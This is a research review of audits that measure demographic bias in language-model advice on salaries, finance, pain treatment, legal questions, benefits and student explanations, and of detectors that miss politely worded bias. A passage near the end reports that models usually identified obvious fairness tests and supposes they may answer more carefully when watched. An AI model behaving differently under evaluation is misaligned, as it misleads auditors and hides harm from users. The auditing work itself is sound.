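The harm from the advice depends on whether people follow it, which Born and colleagues did not test. They cite decades of research in which people's expectations before a negotiation affected the result, and note that a small difference in starting pay grows with each percentage raise. Equity, relocation and work with clients can also lead to wealth and promotion later. So the steering plausibly matters, but nobody has yet followed users from the advice to the job offer.

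### Filling in goals that the user never stated

None of the requests mentioned children, family duties or what the candidate wanted. The versions differed only in the gender cue, so the cue must have caused the different priorities. In effect, the model infers the candidate's gender from a name and fills in goals it associates with that gender.

To find out where these goals might come from, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults to rate each of the 25 terms from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). They compared the ratings with how much more important the models made each term for men than for women. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women (rank correlation −0.71, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings). The estimate is fairly rough because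 there were only 25 terms (95% interval −0.86 to −0.45), but the same relationship appeared in all four models.

This differs from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with opinions a user has expressed, because here the user had expressed none. Born and colleagues think the models may be giving each gender advice that gender is likely to approve of, but they say their design can't establish this. It also can't show whether the behaviour comes from the original training text, later training on human feedback, or something else.

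Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is what economists call statistical discrimination, even when the average is accurate. This answers the objection that the models are only predicting what people want, and that ranking flexibility higher for an unknown woman might be a sensible guess if women on average value it more than men do. They add that the preferences partly reflect existing workplaces, and that gender differences in them shrink when people see the long-term cost to their pay.

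The objection is also more convincing for the ranking than for the salary. Someone can want flexible hours and still want the going rate, although a defender of the models might say that people often accept lower pay in exchange for flexibility. People disagree more broadly about how much of such differences is bias and how much is reasonable tailoring.

### Stated and hinted identity

Before the salary audits, the best-known evidence that a small cue can change a model's judgement came from research on dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise technique, a linguistics experiment in which people listen to the same speaker in two languages or dialects and judge the speaker's character each time. *Nature* published the final version as *AI generates covertly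 racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, one tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and compared the probabilities the model gave to different adjectives as the next word. Because topics also vary with dialect, they ran the tests with unmatched tweets in the two dialects as well, and got broadly the same results.

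When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" as its top adjectives. For speakers of African American English, its top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the hidden associations were more negative than any that American psychologists had recorded from people in a series of studies going back to 1933.

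These adjectives are insulting, so they don't quite fit the definition of indirect bias. The decisions Hofmann and colleagues asked models to make fit it better, because "cook" and "professor" are both polite answers. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In made-up trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. Real courts don't decide cases this way, but the exercise isolates the effect of dialect well.

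Training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, improved only the open judgements. Hofmann and colleagues scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). The score for open questions about African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which lacked this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had it. The score for the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024), Kalluri compared the companies' approach to whack-a-mole, because they had improved only at what critics had already complained about.

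Those models are now old, and newer tests have had more mixed results. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three later models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models were still biased against African American English, and much more so when they rated both tweets in a pair together, as a model might when ranking job applicants.

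Telling the model which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse. This looks like the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues found, but they asked openly about African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect. A model may have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions African Americans but not when it names only their dialect.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and hinted identity by asking models questions that a short story left unanswered, such as which of two people is forgetful. The right response is that nobody can tell. Eight downloadable, open-weight models gave that response 87% of the time when the story named the people's groups, but only 27% when it hinted at those groups, for example by mentioning that one person had wrinkles. With irrelevant details such as a blue pen, the models were right at least 93% of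 the time, so the hints about identity caused the drop.

The wrong answers tended to match stereotypes. On a scale where 0 is no bias and 1 is complete agreement with the stereotype, the average score rose from 0.05 when groups were named to 0.31 when they were hinted at. It was highest, at 0.60, for caste, the hereditary system of social ranking in South Asia. Three closed commercial models were much less biased, averaging 0.10 or below for hints, although GPT-5-mini still guessed more than half the time.

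Gender had the lowest average of the six categories that Vedula and colleagues tested, yet Born and colleagues found gender gaps in every model they tested, including when the request explicitly stated the candidate's gender. Models that avoid guessing in a quiz about stereotypes apparently still give biased advice.

### What existing detectors missed

The most direct test of whether toxicity detectors flag politely worded bias also involves hiring. *They are uncultured* (Dammu, Jung and colleagues, 2024) had eight language models write 1,920 conversations between two coworkers about a job applicant. Either the coworkers were White and the applicant Black, or the coworkers were Brahmins, a historically powerful caste, and the applicant a Dalit, from the group at the bottom of the caste system. The prompt mentioned the applicant's group and qualifications but didn't ask for anything hostile.

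Experts labelled 100 of the conversations for seven kinds of harm, such as questioning a group's competence or treating it as a threat. Dammu and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo against the experts, then used it to label the full set. It found at least one kind of harm in 69% of the conversations about caste and 48% of those about race. In one conversation, a colleague worried about what a Dalit doctor would do to the hospital's "spiritual atmosphere".

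The detectors picked up very little of this. Perspective's average toxicity score was 0.13 for the caste conversations and 0.11 for the race ones, and Detoxify's averages rounded to zero. A third tool, ConvoKit, which measures politeness, rated the conversations slightly on the polite side of neutral. The averages include many harmless conversations, so they understate the scores of the harmful ones. But apart from some outliers, Perspective's scores stayed below 0.3, the level at which its documentation recommended a human review.

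For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 2,820 hiring conversations about candidates with the same experience but different identities. They then ran Perspective, Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety on the conversations. None gave any conversation a score above 0.3. By Phutane and colleagues' own measure, 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates contained at least one harm.

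That measure is so broad that 43.3% of the conversations about candidates with no stated identity were also labelled harmful. One of its examples of harm is the remark that with the right tools, disabled people "can be just as productive as anyone else", which some readers would consider supportive. Agreement among the three people who labelled the first conversations was poor until they had discussed their differences over several rounds. Other remarks are more clearly harmful, such as one suggesting that being blind and a Dalit woman could make daily work a major challenge for the candidate.

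Guard models have a similar weakness. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on twelve existing collections of text. Its F1 score, out of 100, was 90 on one collection of hate speech but between 0 and 1 on the collections of sentences linking occupations with gender. Some of these misses are understandable, because a single sentence in which a nurse is a woman is harmless, and the harm comes from repeating the pattern across many sentences.

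Most of the harm in the hiring conversations is easier to detect than indirect bias. A reader who knows what caste is can recognise the remark about the Dalit doctor as harmful without seeing any other conversation, so a better detector could learn to catch it. Phutane and colleagues trained a small model that did fairly well at finding their eight kinds of harm. None of these studies ran a detector on negotiation advice like that in Born and colleagues' audits, but a list that ranks parental leave above stock options contains nothing offensive for a detector to flag.

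An automated judge that compares answers can still miss differences in content if it measures only tone. *TriEval* (2026) used a judge to compare four models' responses to prompts about different demographic groups, and the judge found bias in 0.0% of cases for every model. Yet one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, described different groups with different traits. The judge did not flag this because the responses were about equally positive and professional.

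## What have audits of AI advice on money, health and law found?

Audits have found the clearest differences between identity groups in advice about money. Some models recommend noticeably different salaries, prices or pay rises when only the user's stated group changes, although the group that loses out often differs between models. The results for health and law are more mixed. A large November 2026 audit of pain treatment found no sign that models disadvantage Black or female patients, and in another audit one model's legal answers favoured women.

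### Pay and prices in India

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested the widest range of identities. In its 39,150 prompts, an Indian technology worker or new graduate asks for a figure for a starting salary, a pay rise, a counter-offer to an employer or the price of freelance work. Each prompt contains one of 87 identity labels, which cover caste, religion, home region, gender, disability and the size of the person's town or village. The other details are the same for every label. The pay-rise prompts, for example, repeat the same set of work histories, in which the person has spent two, five or eight years at one of three companies and has a strong, average or weak record. Every prompt exists in English and in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English.

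Nine models answered the prompts. For each pair of prompts that differed only in the label, Nair and colleagues calculated the relative pair gap:

Δ% = |S<sub>a</sub> − S<sub>b</sub>| / ((S<sub>a</sub> + S<sub>b</sub>)/2) × 100

S<sub>a</sub> and S<sub>b</sub> are the two numbers the model gave. Suppose it tells one graduate to expect 12 lakh rupees a year (a lakh is 100,000) and an otherwise identical graduate to expect 10 lakh. The difference is 2 lakh and the midpoint is 11 lakh, so the gap is 18.2%.

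The gap averaged 20.2% across the nine models. It ranged from 8.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India.

These figures measure the size of the gap, not which graduate gets more. If a model gives the first graduate 12 lakh and the second 10 lakh at one company, then does the reverse at another, the average gap is still 18.2%, even though neither graduate is ahead overall. The 20.2% is therefore the typical size of the change when the label changes, and doesn't show that any particular group is offered less overall.

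To find out whether the same groups kept losing, Nair and colleagues used Kendall's W. They ranked the groups by the number each received, repeated this for every job profile and wording of the question, and measured how well the rankings agreed. With m rankings of n groups, and no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each group's rank total and the average rank total. W is 1 if every ranking is identical. With three groups and three profiles, the rankings 1-2-3, 1-2-3 and 1-3-2 give rank totals of 3, 7 and 8. The average total is 6, so S is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 and W is 0.78. If each group instead came first once, second once and third once, all the totals would be 6 and W would be 0.

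The real values were much closer to 0 than to 1. As a stricter check, shown in the last column of the table, Nair and colleagues correlated the rankings produced by different wordings of the same question and kept the lowest correlation each time.

| Model | Average gap, English | Average gap, Hinglish | Kendall's W, English | Agreement between wordings, English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 7.9% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
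| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7% | 15.2% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 11.3% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.3% | 9.3% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| GLM 5.1 | 16.5% | 20.4% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 19.0% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 38.7% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.0% | 26.9% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Sarvam 105B | 39.8% | 36.0% | 0.12 | −0.08 |

All nine values of W were statistically significant, so the orderings were not pure chance. But the models with some of the largest gaps were also the least consistent. Someone who asks Sarvam 105B about pay may get a very different figure after mentioning their religion, but rewording the question could easily change which religion gets the highest figure.

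The most consistent pattern was that several models gave lower figures to people with an intellectual disability than to people without a disability, across several kinds of question. Models also frequently recommended that freelancers charge customers from villages less than customers from big cities, which costs the freelancer money but helps the village customer.

For most other groups, whether the figures were higher or lower depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher figures to Jains than to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the main religions almost alike. Kimi K2.5 gave its highest figures to non-binary people and its lowest to men. The size of the gaps also depended on the type of question. DeepSeek's were largest in counter-offers and Sarvam's in starting salaries, so an audit that used only one kind of question could have ranked these models quite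 differently.

The prompts cover only technology work and state the person's identity explicitly. Nair and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that reasons before it answers.

### Salary advice in the United States

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* tested older models but repeated each question more often. Four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, recommended an opening salary demand 30 times for each combination of identity, field and seniority. Of 400 comparisons between two identities, such as a man and a woman or a migrant and a refugee, 111 showed a significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. Women, people of colour and refugees tended to get lower figures, and people who called themselves expatriates tended to get higher ones.

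The researchers then combined the identities with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Because these personas were chosen as extremes, the result shows how large the gap can be, not what most users would experience.

The same models showed almost no bias on a knowledge test. When the researchers assigned the models these identities and gave them multiple-choice exam questions, only 5 of 720 comparisons differed significantly, and 2 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. A developer who checked only whether accuracy changed with identity would probably have concluded that the models were fair.

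Few real users introduce themselves as a Hispanic refugee, so in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real conversations to signal the user's identity. They took 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots and added a new question to the end of each, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. The people had reported their gender, ethnicity and age, so the researchers could compare the answers by group. They tested two open-weight models, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion).

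For the same job and qualifications, the models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users, and to older users than to younger ones. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The paper's abstract attributes this gender difference to language models in general, but Qwen3 did not recommend higher salaries to women than to men. It instead recommended higher salaries to non-binary users.

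The largest of these average gaps by gender or ethnicity was just over $400, much smaller than the pooled gender gap of $5,820 in Born and colleagues' audit.

The design is more realistic than an identity label but less controlled, because the whole conversation, including its topic, changes along with the identity. Many participants were told to discuss their values or something controversial, so a model may have reacted to an opinion rather than to the person's identity. Some participants may also have stated their identity outright. The great majority of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to Black Americans.

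### Guesses about what a user owns

Good financial advice depends on what the client already has. If the client doesn't tell a language model, its advice may rest on an assumption that can vary with gender and caste.

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each giving financial advice to an invented Indian user. The user profiles varied in gender, education and employment, and many also stated an age, a caste category or one of 777 districts. GPT-4o also estimated each user's wealth, monthly income and savings, both now and after following the advice. Mahajan called the sum of the three "total resources".

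The headline result is that men ended up with 46.8% more total resources than otherwise identical women. But the paper's own descriptive averages don't produce that number. They put men at about 369,000 rupees and women at about 267,000, a gap of 38%. The discrepancy is much bigger for the profiles that named a district:

| Profiles | Headline gap in men's favour | Gap recomputed from the descriptive averages | Gap between medians |
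|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without caste or district | 46.8% | 38% | 20% |
| With caste | 49.4% | 50% | 15% |
| With district | 7.9% | 47% | 15% |

Mahajan's conclusion that naming a district sharply reduces the gender gap depends on the 7.9%, which the descriptive averages contradict. The two sets of averages match for men in these profiles but not for women, so at least one of the figures for women must be wrong. Even with correct figures, the comparison would be weak, because all the profiles with a district had the same age, while those without caste or district ranged from 18 to 70.

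The medians are lower because a minority of very rich profiles, many of them of old people, raise the averages. For GPT-4o, the average assumed starting wealth was about 700,000 rupees for 70-year-olds and 14,000 for 25-year-olds.

Most of the gender gap also existed before GPT-4o gave any advice. In the profiles without caste or district, it assigned men a starting amount of about 277,000 rupees and women 187,000, which accounts for about 88% of the final difference. The projected gain from following the advice was about 92,000 rupees for men and 80,000 for women. This 15% gap is probably the fairest single measure of the advice itself.

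Caste had a similar effect. India's government groups disadvantaged communities into Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, and calls everyone else "General". The descriptive averages of the final estimates were about 38% lower for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes than for the General category, and about 25% lower for Other Backward Classes. Users who didn't mention caste got estimates at least as high as those for the General category, so mentioning a disadvantaged group apparently lowered the figure.

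Mahajan treats these patterns partly as a sign that the estimates are realistic, because men and upper-caste Indians tend to be richer. Even if the averages are accurate, a woman with substantial savings doesn't benefit from a plan meant for someone with none.

The evidence on the wording of the advice is less clear. A second language model compared the paired answers and judged that those given to men more often mentioned investing, property and starting a business, while those given to women more often mentioned cautious saving, community groups and work from home. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of 200 sampled judgements. But when Mahajan counted topic keywords, the answers for men and women hardly differed.

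### Medical advice and pain treatment

Kearney and colleagues also asked their two models whether the user should seek medical help for a symptom, such as a headache that had lasted two days. A doctor had confirmed that the right answer didn't depend on the user's identity. Both models were more likely to recommend care to most groups of non-White users than to White users, although users of mixed ethnicity were less likely to get that recommendation. Older users were less likely than younger ones to be told to see a doctor, which seems the wrong way round if age should make any difference.

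Llama 3 gave Black and White users significantly different answers on a little under half of the medical questions, but with thousands of conversations per question, even a very small shift is statistically significant. In the charts for gender and ethnicity, most of the overall shifts are roughly 0.1 or less in log odds. A shift of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small shift is most likely to change the answer.

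Pain is a good subject for a more careful test because doctors in the United States give minority patients less pain treatment than White patients, and a model might learn this from medical text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models for this pattern, some with several settings. Each case either stated the patient's race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex or hinted at them with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment.

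In their main analysis, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons with a White man in the same case and found no significant differences after allowing for the number of tests. On 50 cases that a clinician had written, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, which is stronger evidence that any differences were small than a nonsignificant result alone.

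Six differences did remain statistically significant when Young and Matthews corrected for multiple tests within each model separately. All six favoured Black patients, who got slightly higher pain ratings or more frequent offers of an opioid (a strong painkiller such as morphine). The largest differences were 0.17 points on the pain scale and about 10 percentage points in opioid offers.

The conclusion about opioids is weaker. Nine of the 238 differences in how often models offered them could have been larger than 10 percentage points. Many models offered an opioid to nearly every patient, which left little room for a gap. In a smaller set of six cases, the data couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points.

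The recommended opioid dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's identity. For the same cases with a White male patient, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Most of that difference came from a single name, Greg Baker, while the other White male name, Todd Walsh, got ratings much like everyone else's. Young and Matthews didn't test this formally, but it is a good argument for using several names per group, because a simpler audit would have missed the problem.

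They did not preregister the analysis, and they asked for short answers in a fixed format, so a model that writes long notes or reads a full medical record might behave differently. Earlier medical audits they review also disagree. GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender, but GPT-4 and Gemini did not when they assessed pain in 40 real cases. In emergency triage, where staff decide who needs care first, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions in five commercial models. Another triage audit found harmful changes when a patient had a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use, but none for race, language or insurance.

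### Legal rights and public benefits

Kearney and colleagues asked language models legal questions, such as whether a landlord may raise the rent without notice, and recorded whether each answer favoured the user or the other side. Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men. Qwen3 gave more favourable answers to Black users than to White users, and less favourable ones to users of mixed ethnicity.

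Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct, so their results can't show who got the better legal advice. A favourable answer can be bad advice if, for example, a model wrongly tells a tenant that a rent rise is illegal, and the tenant refuses to pay it and loses the flat.

On legal questions, identity groups that got more favourable answers from one model tended to get less favourable answers from the other. Across all the groups, the correlation between the two models' biases was −0.52 for legal questions, compared with 0.68 for medical ones.

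The results for public benefits are more worrying because both models' answers differed by gender in the same direction. Each question described someone's circumstances and asked whether they qualified for a particular US benefit. Gender didn't affect eligibility for any of the benefits, yet both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified. People who are wrongly told that they don't qualify may never apply. However, the correct answer to half of the questions was "not eligible", so a lower rate of positive answers doesn't prove that women got more wrong answers.

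### Explanations for students

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, tested whether models explain science and mathematics differently depending on the student's background. They wrote 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States, and gave them to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B. In one task, the model chose a difficulty level from 1 to 5 to suit the student. In another, it explained a problem to the student, and the researchers used standard readability formulas, based mostly on word and sentence length, to estimate the school grade needed to read the explanation.

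Income had a significant effect in every model, and the prestige of the student's college had the next most consistent effect. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of Indian entrance-exam problems averaged grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. For American students, the averages were 11.23 and 10.62. These differences are modest, but they grew when a student profile combined several disadvantages, and the gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grades.

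Caste and race mostly had no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Race did have an effect in some cases. For example, GPT-4o gave simpler explanations to one group of Hispanic students. Students at historically Black colleges and students at community colleges both got simpler explanations than students at Ivy League universities, so the models may have been responding to the college's prestige rather than race.

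Disabled students usually got simpler explanations, but GPT-OSS 20B gave them more complex ones. Indian students who had studied in Hindi or a regional language got simpler explanations than those who had studied in English. The paper's abstract calls this the largest single effect in India, but in the paper's results the standardised gaps were between 0.14 and 0.26 for language and up to 0.81 for income.

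Gupta and colleagues measured how hard the explanations were to read, not how much anyone learned from them. A shorter, plainer explanation of a physics problem may well be better. The harm is clearer in the difficulty task, where a model that picks easier problems for a low-income student is relying on an assumption about ability that isn't in the profile.

### Which groups did worse

Disabled people and people from rural areas come closest to a consistent pattern. For women, Black users and lower-caste Indians, the direction depends on the question and the model:

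| Group | Lower figures or less favourable answers | Higher figures, more favourable answers or no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Salaries in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*; wealth estimates in Mahajan; benefit eligibility in Kearney and colleagues | Salaries and legal answers from Llama 3 in Kearney and colleagues; pain treatment in Young and Matthews |
| Black users | Salaries in Kearney and colleagues | Advice to seek medical care in Kearney and colleagues; pain treatment in Young and Matthews |
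| Lower castes | Wealth estimates in Mahajan | Most explanations in Gupta and colleagues |
| Disabled people | Pay in Nair and colleagues; complexity of most explanations in Gupta and colleagues | Complexity of explanations from GPT-OSS 20B in Gupta and colleagues |
| Rural people | Prices for village customers in Nair and colleagues; complexity of explanations in Gupta and colleagues | |

Differences between models can't explain all of the disagreement between findings. In Mahajan's audit, GPT-4o estimated much lower wealth for lower-caste users, but it showed no significant caste effect when it explained mathematics and physics to students. Caste may affect the model's estimates of users' wealth without affecting how it teaches them.

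The disagreement over women's salaries is harder to explain, because the two models are closely related. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women in Kearney and colleagues' audit, but Llama 3.3, a later model of the same size, recommended $1,594 more to men in Born and colleagues' audit. One audit signalled gender with an earlier conversation, and the other used a first name and pronouns.

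## Are the measured differences bias, noise or reasonable tailoring?

Some of the measured differences are bias, but the evidence is much stronger in some audits than in others. Chance can't explain the gender gaps in Born and colleagues' salary audit, but it could explain a good part of the 20.2% average gap that Nair and colleagues found in India. A gap can also reverse when an auditor signals the same identity differently. People disagree about whether some of the remaining differences are unfair.

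### The same identity, signalled in different ways

The conflicting results on women's salaries may come from the choice of identity cue. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The prompts were based on Kearney and colleagues' questions about symptoms, starting salaries and legal problems. Each one signalled that the user was Black or White, or male or female, in one of four ways:

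- a note giving the user's first name
- a rewrite of the request in African American English (for race only)
- an earlier conversation with somebody from the group
- a label such as "User is a Black male"

For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far the cue moved the answer from what the model said without any cue. They then correlated these shifts across prompts. If two cues made a model treat the user as a member of the same group, the shifts should match closely. For race, the average correlations were:

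| Cues compared | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The kind of cue mattered more than the group. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, compared with only 0.66 for the same group across different kinds of cue. This is partly expected, because adding an earlier conversation makes the prompt much longer, whoever took part in it.

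More worryingly, in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count was the same for gender, and both counts included salary advice from all three models. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender.

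The majority isn't necessarily right, and it may lean towards names, because three of the sources were lists of names. Many of the gaps were also close to zero, so their direction could easily change. But that can't explain the reversals where the confidence intervals were clearly apart.

To find out why results differed between cues, Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. Llama and GPT-5.2 both identified Black users more than 99% of the time from a label, but Llama did so only 14.5% of the time from dialect and GPT-5.2 only 9.7%. Llama identified them from names between 4.7% and 11.2% of the time, depending on the list of names, and GPT-5.2 between 8.6% and 35.6%. The rate from earlier conversations was below 2%, which may be why Kearney and colleagues, who used earlier conversations, found such small salary gaps.

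Cues also carry information other than identity. When dialect was the cue, OLMo 2 had the largest racial gaps of the three models, even though it never predicted from dialect that a user was Black. It was apparently responding to the form of the sentences. That matters for explaining the gap, but people who write in African American English get different advice whatever the cause.

A hiring experiment separated the effect of a candidate's stated gender from the effect of gendered descriptions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models male and female versions of the same résumés. The models' salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But the versions also described the candidates differently, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions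 separately from the name, title and pronouns, masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight tests, and a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

A gap that appears only with names can still affect many people, because some chatbots remember their users' names. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, according to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024). The study also found that, for GPT-4o mini, harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions.

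### Rating, ranking and spotting the test

The result might also depend on the format of the question. In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. It tested decisions about applicants, not advice to users, so its results don't directly confirm or contradict the salary audits.

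They made 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models scored each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four applicants. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered four groups in each domain and format, remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

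When a test finds no clear bias, the models may be fair or the test may be too weak to detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used two checks to distinguish these possibilities. In one, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.10 at 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The analysis would therefore catch a large bias but could easily miss a small one.

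The other check was an equivalence bound. The researcher decides in advance how big a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule out one that big. Vohra and Ravikiran used the sizes of Lukk's published effects, which for rankings meant a threshold of 0.067 positions. Their hiring data ruled out any penalty above 0.052 positions, but the limits were 0.132 in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could still exist in those two settings. Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, roughly half the advantage Lukk had reported, and the difference wasn't significant after correction.

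The order in which applicants were listed affected their rankings about as much as demographics did. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions. In standardised units, this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the data can't show that position mattered more. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

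The models also usually identified obvious tests. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked all four equal every time, which the instructions allowed. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the request it had been given and asked what it was for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the applicants also differed in quality, which disguised the test.

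The experiment can't show whether the models ranked applicants equal in the obvious tests because they recognised a test and hid their preferences, or because the four applications were otherwise identical. The models also ranked applicants equal every time when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those requests fairness tests just as often.

Audits of advice usually put one user in each conversation, so the comparison between users never appears in the prompt. But a prompt that begins "I am a Dalit" and then asks for a salary figure might still look like a test. If models answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test, these audits understate the bias that ordinary users encounter.

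### Gaps that chance can produce

An average absolute gap is positive even when a model ignores identity completely. Suppose a model recommends either 10 or 12 lakh rupees, each half the time, whoever is asking. Two users with different identities ask it for a figure, and four outcomes are equally likely:

| First user | Second user | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
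| 12 | 10 | +18.2% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 12 | −18.2% | 18.2% |
| 12 | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **0%** | **9.1%** |

The signed gap correctly averages zero, but the absolute gap averages 9.1%. Collecting more data makes the 9.1% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero. The narrow confidence intervals in Nair and colleagues' audit therefore don't show that identity caused the gaps. Gemini 3 Flash had an average gap of 8.1%, with an interval from 8.1% to 8.2%, which shows only that the average is precise.

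Sending the same prompt twice and comparing the answers would show how much they differ by chance. Nair and colleagues report no such baseline, and no results for prompts without an identity label. They did set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely words and removes much, but not all, of the random variation.

Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt could suggest a different salary because of an irrelevant phrase. Adding "I am left-handed" might change the salary as much as adding "I am Jain" does. An auditor would need to test some irrelevant labels to find out whether this happens.

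Kendall's W measures how consistently a model ranks the groups, as the share of the variation in ranks that a fixed ordering of the groups explains. In English, it was between 11% and 27% for the nine models. Random rankings would average about 1% to 6% here (one divided by the number of rankings). So identity seems to have a consistent effect, but most of the variation comes from noise or from effects that change with the job and the wording of the question.

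When Nair and colleagues reworded the English questions, the average agreement between rankings was 0.44 for disability and 0.39 for the size of the user's town or village, but only 0.14 for gender. The lower figures for people with an intellectual disability are therefore more convincing than most of the gender differences in that audit.

Comparing more groups makes the problem worse if the auditor reports the difference between the highest and lowest figures. In the example with 10 and 12 lakh, where the model has no bias, six users would all get the same figure only once in 32 times. The average difference would be 17.6%, almost double the 9.1% for two users.

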